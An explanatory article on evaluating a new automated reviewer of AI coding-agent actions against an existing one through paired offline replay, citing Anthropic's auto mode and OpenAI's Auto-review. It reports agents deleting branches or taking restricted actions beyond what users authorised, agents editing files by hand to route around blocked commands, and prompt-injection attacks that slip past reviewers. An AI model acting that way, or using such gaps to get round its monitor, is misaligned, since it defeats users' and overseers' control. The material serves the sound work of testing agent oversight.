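# Comparing a new automated reviewer with the existing one on the same recorded actions

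## Two reviewers and one set of recorded actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agent products include a reviewer that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. The reviewer may be a person, a model or an ordinary program. An organisation considering replacing its current reviewer (the incumbent) with another (the candidate) wants to know whether the candidate would stop more of the dangerous actions and how much harmless work it would hold up. In a paired offline comparison, both reviewers judge the same recorded actions, and an analyst checks their verdicts against safety labels, which are judgements, made independently of both reviewers, about whether each action was safe to allow.

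Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, logs incidents with its coding agents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In Git, the usual program for managing code, such a command looks like `git push origin --delete old-login-page`. A reviewer has to give its verdict before the command runs. Anthropic wants the reviewer to block it here because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user had named the branches and asked for their removal from the server, the same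 command would have been fine. For review, an action therefore includes both the command and whatever context a reviewer needs to judge it.

Often the existing reviewer is the user, who gets a prompt and approves the command, sometimes without reading it, and the new reviewer is a model that would make those decisions instead. In other cases a model already does the reviewing and the new reviewer is its next version. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an upgrade. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which hardened its reviewing model against them. Apollo then ran a further set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The hardened version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of the attacks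 that the old one had caught. Calculating either figure requires both versions' verdicts on the same attacks, and a single overall score would have hidden the 2%.

Upgrades like this come often. In a footnote to the same announcement, Anthropic warns that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results of a test Anthropic had just commissioned. Rewriting a reviewing model's instructions also produces a new candidate, even if the model stays the same.

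### Auto-review and auto mode

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions within those limits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond them, it has to ask, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. The second agent receives the exact request and a compact transcript (the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs), but none of the main agent's hidden reasoning. It returns a verdict and a rationale. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied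 7. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox limits don't change. By default, Codex sends approval prompts to the user, and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, recommends starting with that option for most tasks. In the desktop app, Auto-review appears in the menu only after the user has enabled it in the settings.

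Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one plan. Fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of instructions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. The model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, only if the filter flags it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission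 mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code onwards. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Catches, misses and false blocks

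A reviewer can make a mistake by allowing an unsafe action (a miss) or blocking a safe one (a false block). The catch rate, called sensitivity in statistics and recall in machine learning, is the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer blocks, so a reviewer with a catch rate of 84% misses 16% of them. How often each mistake occurs also depends on the base rate, the share of all reviewed actions that are unsafe.

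An invented example makes this concrete. A company has recorded 20,000 actions that its coding agent proposed, and it has a safety label for every one of them. The labels mark 100 actions as unsafe and 19,900 as safe, so the base rate is 0.5%. Both the incumbent and the candidate have judged all 20,000. Their verdicts on the unsafe actions come out like this:

| Unsafe actions | Incumbent blocks | Incumbent allows | Total |
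|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate blocks | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| Candidate allows | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

And on the safe ones:

| Safe actions | Incumbent blocks | Incumbent allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate blocks | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Candidate allows | 60 | 19,690 | 19,750 |
| Total | 100 | 19,800 | 19,900 |

The candidate's catch rate is 84%, compared with 76% for the incumbent, but it also makes 150 false blocks, compared with 100. Switching would therefore add eight catches and fifty interruptions of harmless work.

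Those eight are a net figure. The candidate blocks 14 unsafe actions that the incumbent allows (candidate-only catches), and the incumbent blocks 6 that the candidate allows (incumbent-only catches). If the company switches, it will start allowing actions like those 6, so someone should look at what they are.

Most of the actions that a user would see either reviewer block are safe and should have gone ahead, because unsafe actions are rare. The candidate blocks only about 0.75% of safe actions, but there are 199 safe actions for every unsafe one, so 150 of the 234 actions it blocks are safe. For the incumbent, the figure is 100 out of 176.

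For the same reason, the share of actions that a reviewer approves is weak evidence about its quality. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but a flawless reviewer in the invented example would approve 99.5%, and Trębacz and colleagues report a 99.1% approval rate for Auto-review as a point in its favour. Anthropic also observes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This fits the idea that people stop reading routine prompts, but it would fit equally well if plans were wrong more often than commands. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each met one planted dangerous command, is much better evidence about whether people approve prompts by reflex.

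Agreement between the two reviewers is no more informative. In the example they give the same verdict on 70 + 10 + 40 + 19,690 = 19,810 actions, or 99.05%. This doesn't show that the candidate is a safe substitute, because the figure would be the same if the two reviewers changed places, which would turn every gain from the switch into a loss. A reviewer that allows everything would agree with the incumbent even more often than the candidate does. The incumbent blocks 176 actions, so the two would agree on the other 19,824, or 99.12%, even though a reviewer that allows everything has a catch rate of zero. Nearly all the agreement comes from the 19,690 safe actions that both reviewers allow. The reviewers disagree on only 190 actions, and the safety labels are needed to determine which reviewer was right on each.

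### Why both reviewers judge the same actions

The comparison is paired because every action carries two verdicts, one from each reviewer, and the analyst compares them action by action. It is offline because the reviewers judge recordings. If the candidate allows the deletion of the branches during a replay, no branch disappears, and the company finds out about the mistake for free. (The price is that a recording cannot show what the agent would have done next after a different verdict.)

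Pairing matters because unsafe actions differ enormously in how hard they are to spot. An attempt to upload a file of passwords to an unknown website is an easy catch. A deletion that looks exactly like routine tidying, in a folder that happens to belong to somebody else, is a hard one. In the example, 70 of the unsafe actions were easy enough for both reviewers and 10 got past both. These 80 add the same amount to each reviewer's score, so they drop out when one score is subtracted from the other:

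(70 + 14)/100 − (70 + 6)/100 = (14 − 6)/100 = 8 percentage points.

Both reviewers judged the same recorded actions, so neither was at a disadvantage from being given harder ones. A harder set of recordings could still change the size of the gap between them.

An unpaired comparison, in which each reviewer judges different actions, lacks this protection. Suppose the company had skipped the replay and put the candidate to work on half of its projects and the incumbent on the other half, with 50 of the unsafe actions in each. Suppose also that the candidate got the trickier projects, including all ten of the actions that neither reviewer can catch. The candidate blocks 84 of the other 90 unsafe actions, or about 93%, so it would stop roughly 37 of the 50 in its half, or 74%, because only 40 of them are actions it could catch. The incumbent blocks 76 of those 90, or about 84%, so it would stop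 roughly 42 of its 50. The candidate would now look ten points worse instead of eight points better, even though the reviewers and the actions are the same.

Assigning the projects at random would guard against a lopsided split like this on average, but chance could still matter a lot with only 50 unsafe actions on each side. Replaying every action to both reviewers removes that source of chance too.

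### The flagged sessions of 2026

Anthropic has published an unpaired comparison of this type, based on real usage. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

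The two groups of sessions may have differed in much more than their reviewer, so we can't conclude from the numbers that auto mode prevents more than half of the serious harm that human approvers let through.

To begin with, users could choose their mode. Anthropic's own documentation recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks. Someone who follows this advice will approve by hand when working near a production database and switch to auto mode for an afternoon of routine refactoring. Manual sessions would then contain more production-level harm even if the two reviewers were equally good, simply because more of those sessions had a production system within reach. That the gap appears at every severity level is some reassurance against a fluke at one cut-off. It does nothing about this problem, since riskier work would plausibly raise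 the numbers all the way up the scale. (The bias could also run the other way: longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm, which would count against auto mode.)

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. If 63 manual sessions and 63 auto mode sessions contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as published, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. There is no particular reason to think the flagging was this uneven, but a comparison of flagged sessions has to rule it out.

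"Manually approved" may not mean that a person read the command. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. Manual mode follows these broad rules and auto mode ignores them, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that no one looked at. That would be a good reason to prefer auto mode as a product, but it would be weak evidence that the classifier judges a given command better than a person who reads it.

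The grading could also bias the result in favor of auto mode. If the grading model assesses harm in much the same way as the classifier, it is likely to pass actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, making the auto mode sessions look safer than they were. Human approvals don't get this advantage, because people's mistakes differ from the grader's.

Auto mode may well be the safer of the two for a typical user, and the experiment with the paid testers supports this. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is due to the reviewer, and regrading the same sessions more carefully wouldn't settle that. A replay would give a much better estimate. It would run the classifier on the actions that came up for approval in the manual sessions, which already have human verdicts, and count the harmful actions the classifier blocks and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

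## Recording actions and replaying them to both reviewers

A replay is only as good as what someone saved when the agent proposed the action. For the branch deletion in the previous section, a usable record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact action | `git push origin --delete old-login-page`, proposed in the folder `shop-frontend` |
| User's instructions | "clean up old branches", plus everything else the user had typed |
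| Transcript so far | The agent's messages, its earlier commands and their outputs, including the list of branches on the server |
| Policy in force | The reviewer's instructions and the company's own rules, as they stood that day |
| Files and permissions | A copy of the repository, the servers it connects to, and what the agent's login can change there |
| Session identifier | Session 4127, action 38 |
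| Incumbent's verdict | Allow, with the rationale, the model's name and the time it took |

Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions on the user's machine by default, according to OpenAI, so part of this record may already exist. But a transcript doesn't contain the repository's state at the time, and several of the other fields are easy to save in a form that spoils the comparison.

The record of an action needs the contents of any script the agent wrote and then ran, along with the whole chain of commands. If an agent writes a script called `tidy.py` and then runs `python tidy.py`, the second command alone doesn't show a reviewer what the script does. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate what such a script does, and to treat a chain of commands joined with `&&` as one action. Editing a recorded command is also risky. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes the folder named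 in the variable `DIR`. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that the classifier blocks this command if the variable has no value in the conversation it receives, because it can't determine what would be deleted. If an analyst fills in the folder's name, the candidate gets an easier action to judge than the incumbent had.

The user's instructions can disappear from a reviewer's input partway through a session. Auto mode's classifier treats a remark like "don't push" as a reason to block, and it checks the transcript for such remarks each time it reviews an action. But when a conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it, which can remove the remark. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the early change that introduced Codex's reviewer, gave that reviewer only a bounded stretch of recent history. The record should therefore hold both the full conversation and the shortened version that the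 incumbent received. With only the full one, a candidate might block a push that the incumbent allowed, simply because the user's objection was in the candidate's input and not in the incumbent's.

Policies differ between customers and change over time. Companies can replace part of Auto-review's policy with their own text, and they can tell auto mode's classifier which storage and code hosts they trust. Once an administrator marks a storage bucket as trusted, an upload to it that would have been a leak becomes routine. The harm an action does also depends on the state of the files. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work, so it does much less damage when there isn't any. Claude Code runs `git status` before such commands and passes the result to the classifier.

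The session identifier links related actions, such as a blocked command and the agent's next three attempts at it. The name of the model behind each of the existing reviewer's verdicts is also worth saving, because the model can vary. The first version of Codex's reviewer used GPT-5.4 when it was available and otherwise used whichever model was running the main agent, so a log of its verdicts could mix verdicts from different models. That version also computed a risk score and approved an action only if the score was below 80. If the log includes the scores, an analyst can later test other cut-offs.

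(Records like these contain passwords and private code, so someone will want to redact them. But a reviewer that reads "REDACTED" where a live access token used to be has lost the detail that made the upload dangerous. A fake token in the same format is a better substitute.)

### Stopping the record at the decision

The replay input has to end at the moment the incumbent gave its verdict. The log of the branch deletion might later include a user message saying "no, only the local ones!" A candidate that receives this message will block the deletion, but that shouldn't count in its favor because the incumbent decided without the message.

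Other leaks are harder to notice. Both Codex and Claude Code return a denial to the agent along with a reason, so the incumbent's verdict appears in the transcript right after the action. A script that cuts the transcript one entry too late shows that verdict to the candidate. A candidate that can inspect the current repository may find that the branch is gone, or that somebody has restored it. If the company wrote a new rule because of this incident, a candidate with that rule in its instructions will catch this incident whether or not it would catch others.

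Verdicts from earlier in the session can stay in the record, since a reviewer in use would have them too. They may even make an action harder to judge. When Anthropic examined its classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took the user's approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Leaving the earlier approval out of the record would remove the cause of that mistake.

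### Identical input, or the input each would have in use

A company might want to know whether the new reviewer judges better than the existing one when both get identical input. It might also want to know whether it would be better off after switching, when the new reviewer will get whatever input its own design provides. Each question needs its own replay, and the answers can differ.

Anthropic has tried several inputs for the same classifier. When it added the agent's messages and tool results, which auto mode normally leaves out, the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. Anthropic guesses that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. A version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest unsafe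 actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, so we don't know how large the effects were. Still, the input clearly matters enough that we should treat it as part of the reviewer.

A company choosing between this classifier and Auto-review should test each with its own usual input. Auto-review, unlike the classifier, receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs. Leaving these out for both reviewers would remove evidence Auto-review normally relies on, while including them for both would probably make the classifier do worse than it would in use. In either case, the company couldn't use the results to decide which product to install.

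The upgrade that followed Apollo Research's attacks also shows why it's worth saving more information than the existing reviewer receives. Anthropic says that it hardened the classifier primarily by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and what state it is in. A replay that fed the old input to both versions would have missed much of that improvement. To run the fairer test, Anthropic would have needed to know whether each repository was public at the time of the recorded action, even if the old version never used that information.

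Replaying identical input still helps show where a gain comes from. If the incumbent in the invented example went from 76% to 83% when it received the candidate's input, the company could get nearly all the benefit without changing the model.

OpenAI says that Auto-review can run read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does. This complicates replay because nobody can predict which files it will open. A faithful replay therefore needs a saved environment, a copy of the disk as it was at the time of the decision. But for the branch deletion, the most useful check might be who last worked on the branch, and that information may exist only on the server. If such a check fails during replay, the candidate has less to go on than it would in use, and the analyst should mark the verdict. These verdicts may be few, but they probably involve harder cases, since the reviewer tried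 to look something up before deciding.

Some reviewers are available only inside the product they come in. *Ajar* (2026), which measured several defences for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code by getting the agent to propose each test call. The researchers put the instruction to make the call in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, as one would expect from a classifier that checks the user's messages for authorisation. An analyst who pasted recorded actions into the user's turn could easily conclude that auto mode never blocks anything.

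### Which actions to count

Many actions never reach a reviewer, so any rate depends on whether the denominator includes them. Trębacz and colleagues give two approval figures for Auto-review: 99.1% of the actions it reviewed, and 99.93% of all actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox. Both are correct, but the second would be very high for almost any reviewer, because more than nine in ten of all actions needed no approval.

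The choice matters more for misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the exact target or the risk may not be. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel stale jobs, restart services or clear out stored files, in isolated containers with simulated tools. A rule determined in advance which targets each request authorised, and a model used these lists to judge every action that changed something. Of the 253 such actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

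| AmPermBench actions | Unsafe | Missed | Miss rate | Safe | Blocked by mistake | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

Some of the edits were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the command for a task, it often opened the file that listed the jobs or stored objects and changed the entries by hand. The miss rate is 81.0% with the edits included and 70.3% without them. The higher figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to use auto mode on such tasks, because an unsafe edit does damage whether or not a classifier checked it. The lower figure is the one to use when comparing two classifiers that would both skip these edits. Including the edits also lowers the false block rate, although the classifier's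 verdicts are the same.

Anthropic reports a 17% miss rate for the same classifier, and the file edits explain little of the difference. Leaving them out lowers Ji and colleagues' rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, still more than 50 points above Anthropic's figure. The two tests used very different actions. Anthropic used 52 overeager actions from its own employees' sessions, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say neither of their rates is directly comparable with the 17%.

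In a paired comparison, actions that neither reviewer would judge can't affect the count of gains and losses, but they can change every percentage. All 20,000 actions in the invented example went to review. If the agent had also made 80,000 unreviewed file edits, 50 of them unsafe, and the analyst had included them, the candidate's catch rate would fall from 84% to 56% (84 out of 150) and the incumbent's from 76% to about 51%. The candidate's lead would shrink from 8 points to just over 5, and its false-block rate would drop from 0.75% to 0.15%. The switch would still add eight catches and fifty false blocks. The simplest rule is to count only the actions that at least one of the two reviewers would judge in use. If the candidate would review file edits and the incumbent doesn't, the analyst includes the edits and records "allow" as the incumbent's verdict on each.

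Some actions may be missing for only one reviewer. In *Ajar*, the agent inside Claude Code never issued some of the test calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer calls than the other defences' scores. A paired analysis should exclude those calls for every reviewer and report how many it excluded, since they may have been unusually easy or hard.

Retries, by contrast, add actions. Ji and colleagues found that when auto mode blocked legitimate restart commands, the agent retried them one at a time, which inflated the counts of both actions and false blocks. An analyst can use the session identifier to group the retries with the first attempt and count the group once.

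### Verdicts that change from run to run

A reviewer that is a model may give a different verdict when it gets the same input again. In GitHub's code review, separate runs of the same model can spot different bugs in a proposed change, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). A verdict to allow or block an action is much simpler than a list of bugs, so it may well be more stable, but a company should measure this for its own reviewers.

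Replaying the same actions to the incumbent twice shows how often it disagrees with itself. Suppose the incumbent in the invented example is a model, and two replays of the 20,000 actions give different verdicts on 60 of them. The candidate and the incumbent disagree on 190. If the candidate were just another run of the incumbent, we'd expect about 60 disagreements, so the two reviewers really do differ. If the incumbent had disagreed with itself on 180 actions, its own variation could account for most of the 190 disagreements.

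A little algebra shows what this variation does to the gains and losses. Say that the incumbent blocks a given unsafe action with probability *p* and the candidate blocks it with probability *q*, independently. Then:

- chance of a candidate-only catch: *q*(1 − *p*)
- chance of an incumbent-only catch: *p*(1 − *q*)
- first minus second: *q* − *p*

If both reviewers block the action half the time (*p* = *q* = 0.5), each kind of disagreement occurs in a quarter of comparisons even though the reviewers are equally good. Random variation therefore adds equally to the gains and losses on average, so it doesn't inflate the expected net gain, which is eight in the invented example. But some of the six incumbent-only catches may be actions the incumbent would have missed on another run.

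To find out which ones, the company can run each reviewer ten times on the same actions and record how often it blocks each action. An action that the incumbent blocks all ten times and the candidate never blocks is a real loss. The reruns should cover the 190 disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Rerunning only the disagreements would save money but give a biased picture, because some of them will disappear as chance results while the agreements that were also due to chance go unchecked.

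Combining the ten verdicts by majority vote would also be a mistake unless the reviewer will work that way in use, because a panel's catch rate can differ from that of any single run. GitHub's cheapest tier does use a vote among four reviewers, and Help Net Security notes that a bug spotted by only one of them can fall below the threshold.

Repetition also helps in reading published results. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, each of 72 attack scenarios ran ten times, and 5.83% of the 720 attempts succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. That's 42 successes. They could be 42 different scenarios that each worked once, or five that worked nearly every time, and a developer would respond to these very differently. (The agent's behaviour varies between runs as well, so not all of the variation would come from the reviewer.)

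The existing reviewer's original verdicts provide a check on the whole procedure. If two replays through that reviewer differ from each other on 60 actions but each differs from the original verdicts on 400, something is wrong with the replay. Perhaps the record is missing part of the input, or the provider has since changed the model.

### Timeouts and broken replies

Sometimes a reviewer returns no usable verdict because it times out or its reply is malformed. Claude Code doesn't run an action if it can't parse the classifier's reply. The first version of Codex's reviewer also denied the action after a timeout, a malformed reply or any other error. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex distinguishes timeouts from denials, and the agent gets a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

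If the product blocks the action in these cases, the analyst should count it as a block, because that's what the user would experience. The analyst should also report the number of such blocks next to the catch rate, because a reviewer that crashed on every action would have a catch rate of 100%. For example, if 7 of the candidate's 84 catches were timeouts and none of the incumbent's were, the candidate would have recognised only 77 unsafe actions, one more than the incumbent. A faster server could then reduce the candidate's lead from 8 catches to 1.

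Dropping the failures is worse, since they are unlikely to be random. Long transcripts take more time to read, so they may time out more often. Anthropic also describes cases in which a separate safety check blocks the classifier's request, and an action full of hostile content seems more likely to trigger this than a harmless one. The replay should use the same time limit and number of retries as the live product. If a server was overloaded during the replay, the analyst should run the affected actions again for both reviewers.

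### Using a stored human verdict

When the existing reviewer is a person, their verdicts on a replay are often less realistic than their original ones. People remember earlier cases, and someone judging a hundred recorded commands will pay more attention than someone who wants to get on with their work. In its experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic therefore compared the verdicts they gave during their coding sessions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

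Although the result was lopsided, the human verdicts varied with session length. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each recorded human verdict should therefore include how many prompts the person had already answered, and the stored verdicts should come from sessions about as long as the ones the candidate will work in. Anthropic doesn't say what transcript the classifier received with each command, so we can't tell how closely its input matched the testers'.

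A stored verdict can replace a replay only if a person decided on that action. As with the flagged sessions, an "allow" in a log may have come from a rule. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Each action also has only one verdict, so the company can't compare the incumbent's verdicts across repeated runs. It could show the same prompts to a second group of people, but this would measure how much people differ from each other as well as how much one person varies.

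### What the log leaves out

The existing reviewer affects which actions the log contains, and replaying the log can't correct for this. A company that moves from manual approval to auto mode would naturally replay the commands that its users had to approve. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with `python` run unreviewed. Such commands can do almost anything, yet they would be missing from a log of approval prompts. Auto mode sets aside broad rules like this, so its classifier would have to judge commands that the replay didn't include.

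The recording also lacks outcomes for actions the existing reviewer blocked. If it blocked a deletion, nobody can observe whether the deletion would have done any harm. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the trial only if the judge releases him.

In the invented example, the incumbent blocks 6 unsafe and 60 safe actions that the candidate would allow. These 66 actions are the ones that would start to run after a switch, and none has an outcome because the incumbent blocked them. If the company took its labels from incidents, they could reveal the 14 unsafe actions that only the candidate catches but not the 6 that only the incumbent catches, so the candidate would seem to have no disadvantage. The labels therefore have to come from someone's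 judgement of each action, whether it was allowed or blocked.

Relying on known problems can also make the candidate look worse than it is. OpenAI tested a code-review model only on issues that people had already identified, and it acknowledges that the test can't show whether any new findings are correct. With labels like these, if the candidate blocked a dangerous action that nobody had noticed, the block would be counted as false.

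The last gap concerns what the agent does after a block. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials within OpenAI. If this held for the candidate's 150 false blocks, fewer than 75 would leave the agent stuck or waiting for the user, so the raw count would overstate the disruption. But the figure may not apply to another reviewer, because Codex gives the agent a rationale for the denial and tells it not to look for a workaround, whereas in most Claude Code sessions the agent receives only the name of the rule it broke. With less explanation, an agent may find it harder to recover.

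A different verdict also changes the rest of the session. For example, a recording might show the agent packing a customer database into an archive, creating a public link to it and posting the link, all with the incumbent's approval. A replay might credit the candidate with three catches, even though the agent might not have attempted the last two steps if the first had been blocked. Counting only the first catch in each session avoids this overcounting, but after the block the agent might also have found another route that the candidate would have missed. In AmPermBench, agents that lacked the right command edited the underlying file instead, and an agent whose command is blocked could plausibly do the same.

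With a saved environment, the company can investigate some of these cases directly. It restores the copy, gives the agent the candidate's denial and lets the agent continue in isolation. It repeats this several times because the agent won't always do the same thing. This is expensive, so it makes most sense for sessions in which the candidate blocked something the incumbent had allowed. A live trial in which the candidate's verdicts have no effect would not show how the agent responds to the candidate's blocks, because the agent would never encounter them.

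## Getting safety labels that depend on neither reviewer

Labellers have to settle what "unsafe" means before they can decide which reviewer was right about an action. "Unsafe" could mean that the action might cause harm, that the user didn't authorise it, or that it breaks the company's written policy.

These usually go together, but they don't have to. Suppose an agent proposes `git push origin --delete old-login-page` in three different situations:

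| Situation | Could cause harm? | Unauthorised? | Against policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user said only "clean up old branches" and may have meant the local copies. The agent has confirmed that the main branch contains all of this branch's work. | No | Yes | No |
| The user named the branch and asked for its removal from the server. It holds a colleague's only copy of some unfinished work. | Yes | No | No |
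| The user named the branch, and the agent has confirmed that its work is in the main branch. Company policy requires a colleague's approval for any deletion on the server. | No | No | Yes |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of test cases in *SameFact*. Both cases in a pair have the same task, history and proposed action, but they differ in a single fact that makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The fact might be whether an authorisation record covers the action, whether a rule permits it, what effect it would have, or whether its destination or purpose falls within what somebody consented to.

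The definition used to label actions can decide the comparison. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch of deletions. OpenAI wants Auto-review to block actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm. Blocking the deletion in the table's top row would be correct by Anthropic's standard and arguably a false block by OpenAI's. If a company adopted either vendor's definition, its results would partly measure how closely each product follows that definition.

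In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, in which hostile text hijacks the agent, when the test covered remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers. It denied 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but the test is much weaker if people decide that a case isn't serious only after the reviewer has allowed it.

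The simplest protection is to have labellers answer the three questions separately, and to fix in advance how the answers combine. One workable definition is that an action is unsafe to allow if it breaks a written rule, or if it could cause harm that is hard to undo and the user hasn't authorised it. Under this definition, the deletion is unsafe in the bottom row and safe in the other two. The middle row may look odd, since a colleague is about to lose work. A company that wants its reviewer to protect colleagues from each other's mistakes can remove the exception for authorised actions when the files belong to someone else. If it has kept all three answers, it can make that change without relabelling anything.

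The definition also has to cover actions that nobody can confirm were permitted. In *DeputyBench*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested agents on office tasks in which company records determine what the requester may do. When they removed the deciding records, they counted any restricted action as a failure, because the agent could not have known that it was permitted. Agents took such actions in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records showed clearly that the requester lacked permission. The same standard makes sense for a reviewer, because an agent that deletes a branch without checking its contents has taken a risk even if the branch turns out to hold nothing of value.

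### Using a verdict as the label

A label is independent of the reviewers if it isn't based on either one's verdict, the labeller doesn't know either verdict, and the labeller doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as either reviewer. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

OpenAI's reported 99.1% approval rate for Auto-review is based on the verdicts of the existing reviewer, the user. Trębacz and colleagues sampled internal Codex sessions from March 2026 and measured how often Auto-review approved actions that users had approved. This measure treats every user approval as correct, so if a user approved something dangerous and Auto-review blocked it, the block lowered Auto-review's score.

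In the invented example, the incumbent allows 19,824 actions, 24 of them unsafe. The candidate allows 19,700 of those 19,824, so its acceptance rate is 99.4%. The 124 it blocks include the 14 unsafe actions that only the candidate catches. These catches are the best reason to install the candidate, but they lower its acceptance rate. A reviewer that allowed every action would score 100%.

OpenAI presents the acceptance rate as a measure of usability, which is reasonable because it shows roughly how often the new reviewer would stop actions that users had approved. OpenAI tested safety separately, on synthetic cases. But the acceptance rate can't support the claim that Auto-review judges better than users do, because users may approve commands without fully understanding them. Trębacz and colleagues list this problem among the reasons for building it. The rate also leaves out the actions users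 refused, so it can't show how many of those Auto-review would have let through.

Collections of real incidents can depend on a reviewer's verdict in a less obvious way, because the verdict may determine which incidents are included. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. That's a sensible way to find rare events, and Anthropic used them both to tune its classifier and to test it. If someone used the same 52 to compare the classifier with human approval, the employees would be scored as correct on every action they had denied, because those denials put the actions in the collection. Dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed would be missing.

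Labelling is also difficult when the existing reviewer is the user, because a user who clicks "allow" on the deletion has, in a sense, authorised it. If the labeller accepts the click as authorisation, nothing the user approves can be labelled unauthorised, and the user can never be found to have wrongly approved an unauthorised action. The label should therefore depend on what the user had asked for before the prompt appeared. This will sometimes be unfair to a user who read the command and did want it, which is one reason to let labellers mark an action as unclear.

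### Labellers who know the verdict

A labeller who examines an action afresh may still defer to a verdict shown on the screen. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a related randomised trial in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advisory programme for farms. They made four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and for each one a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

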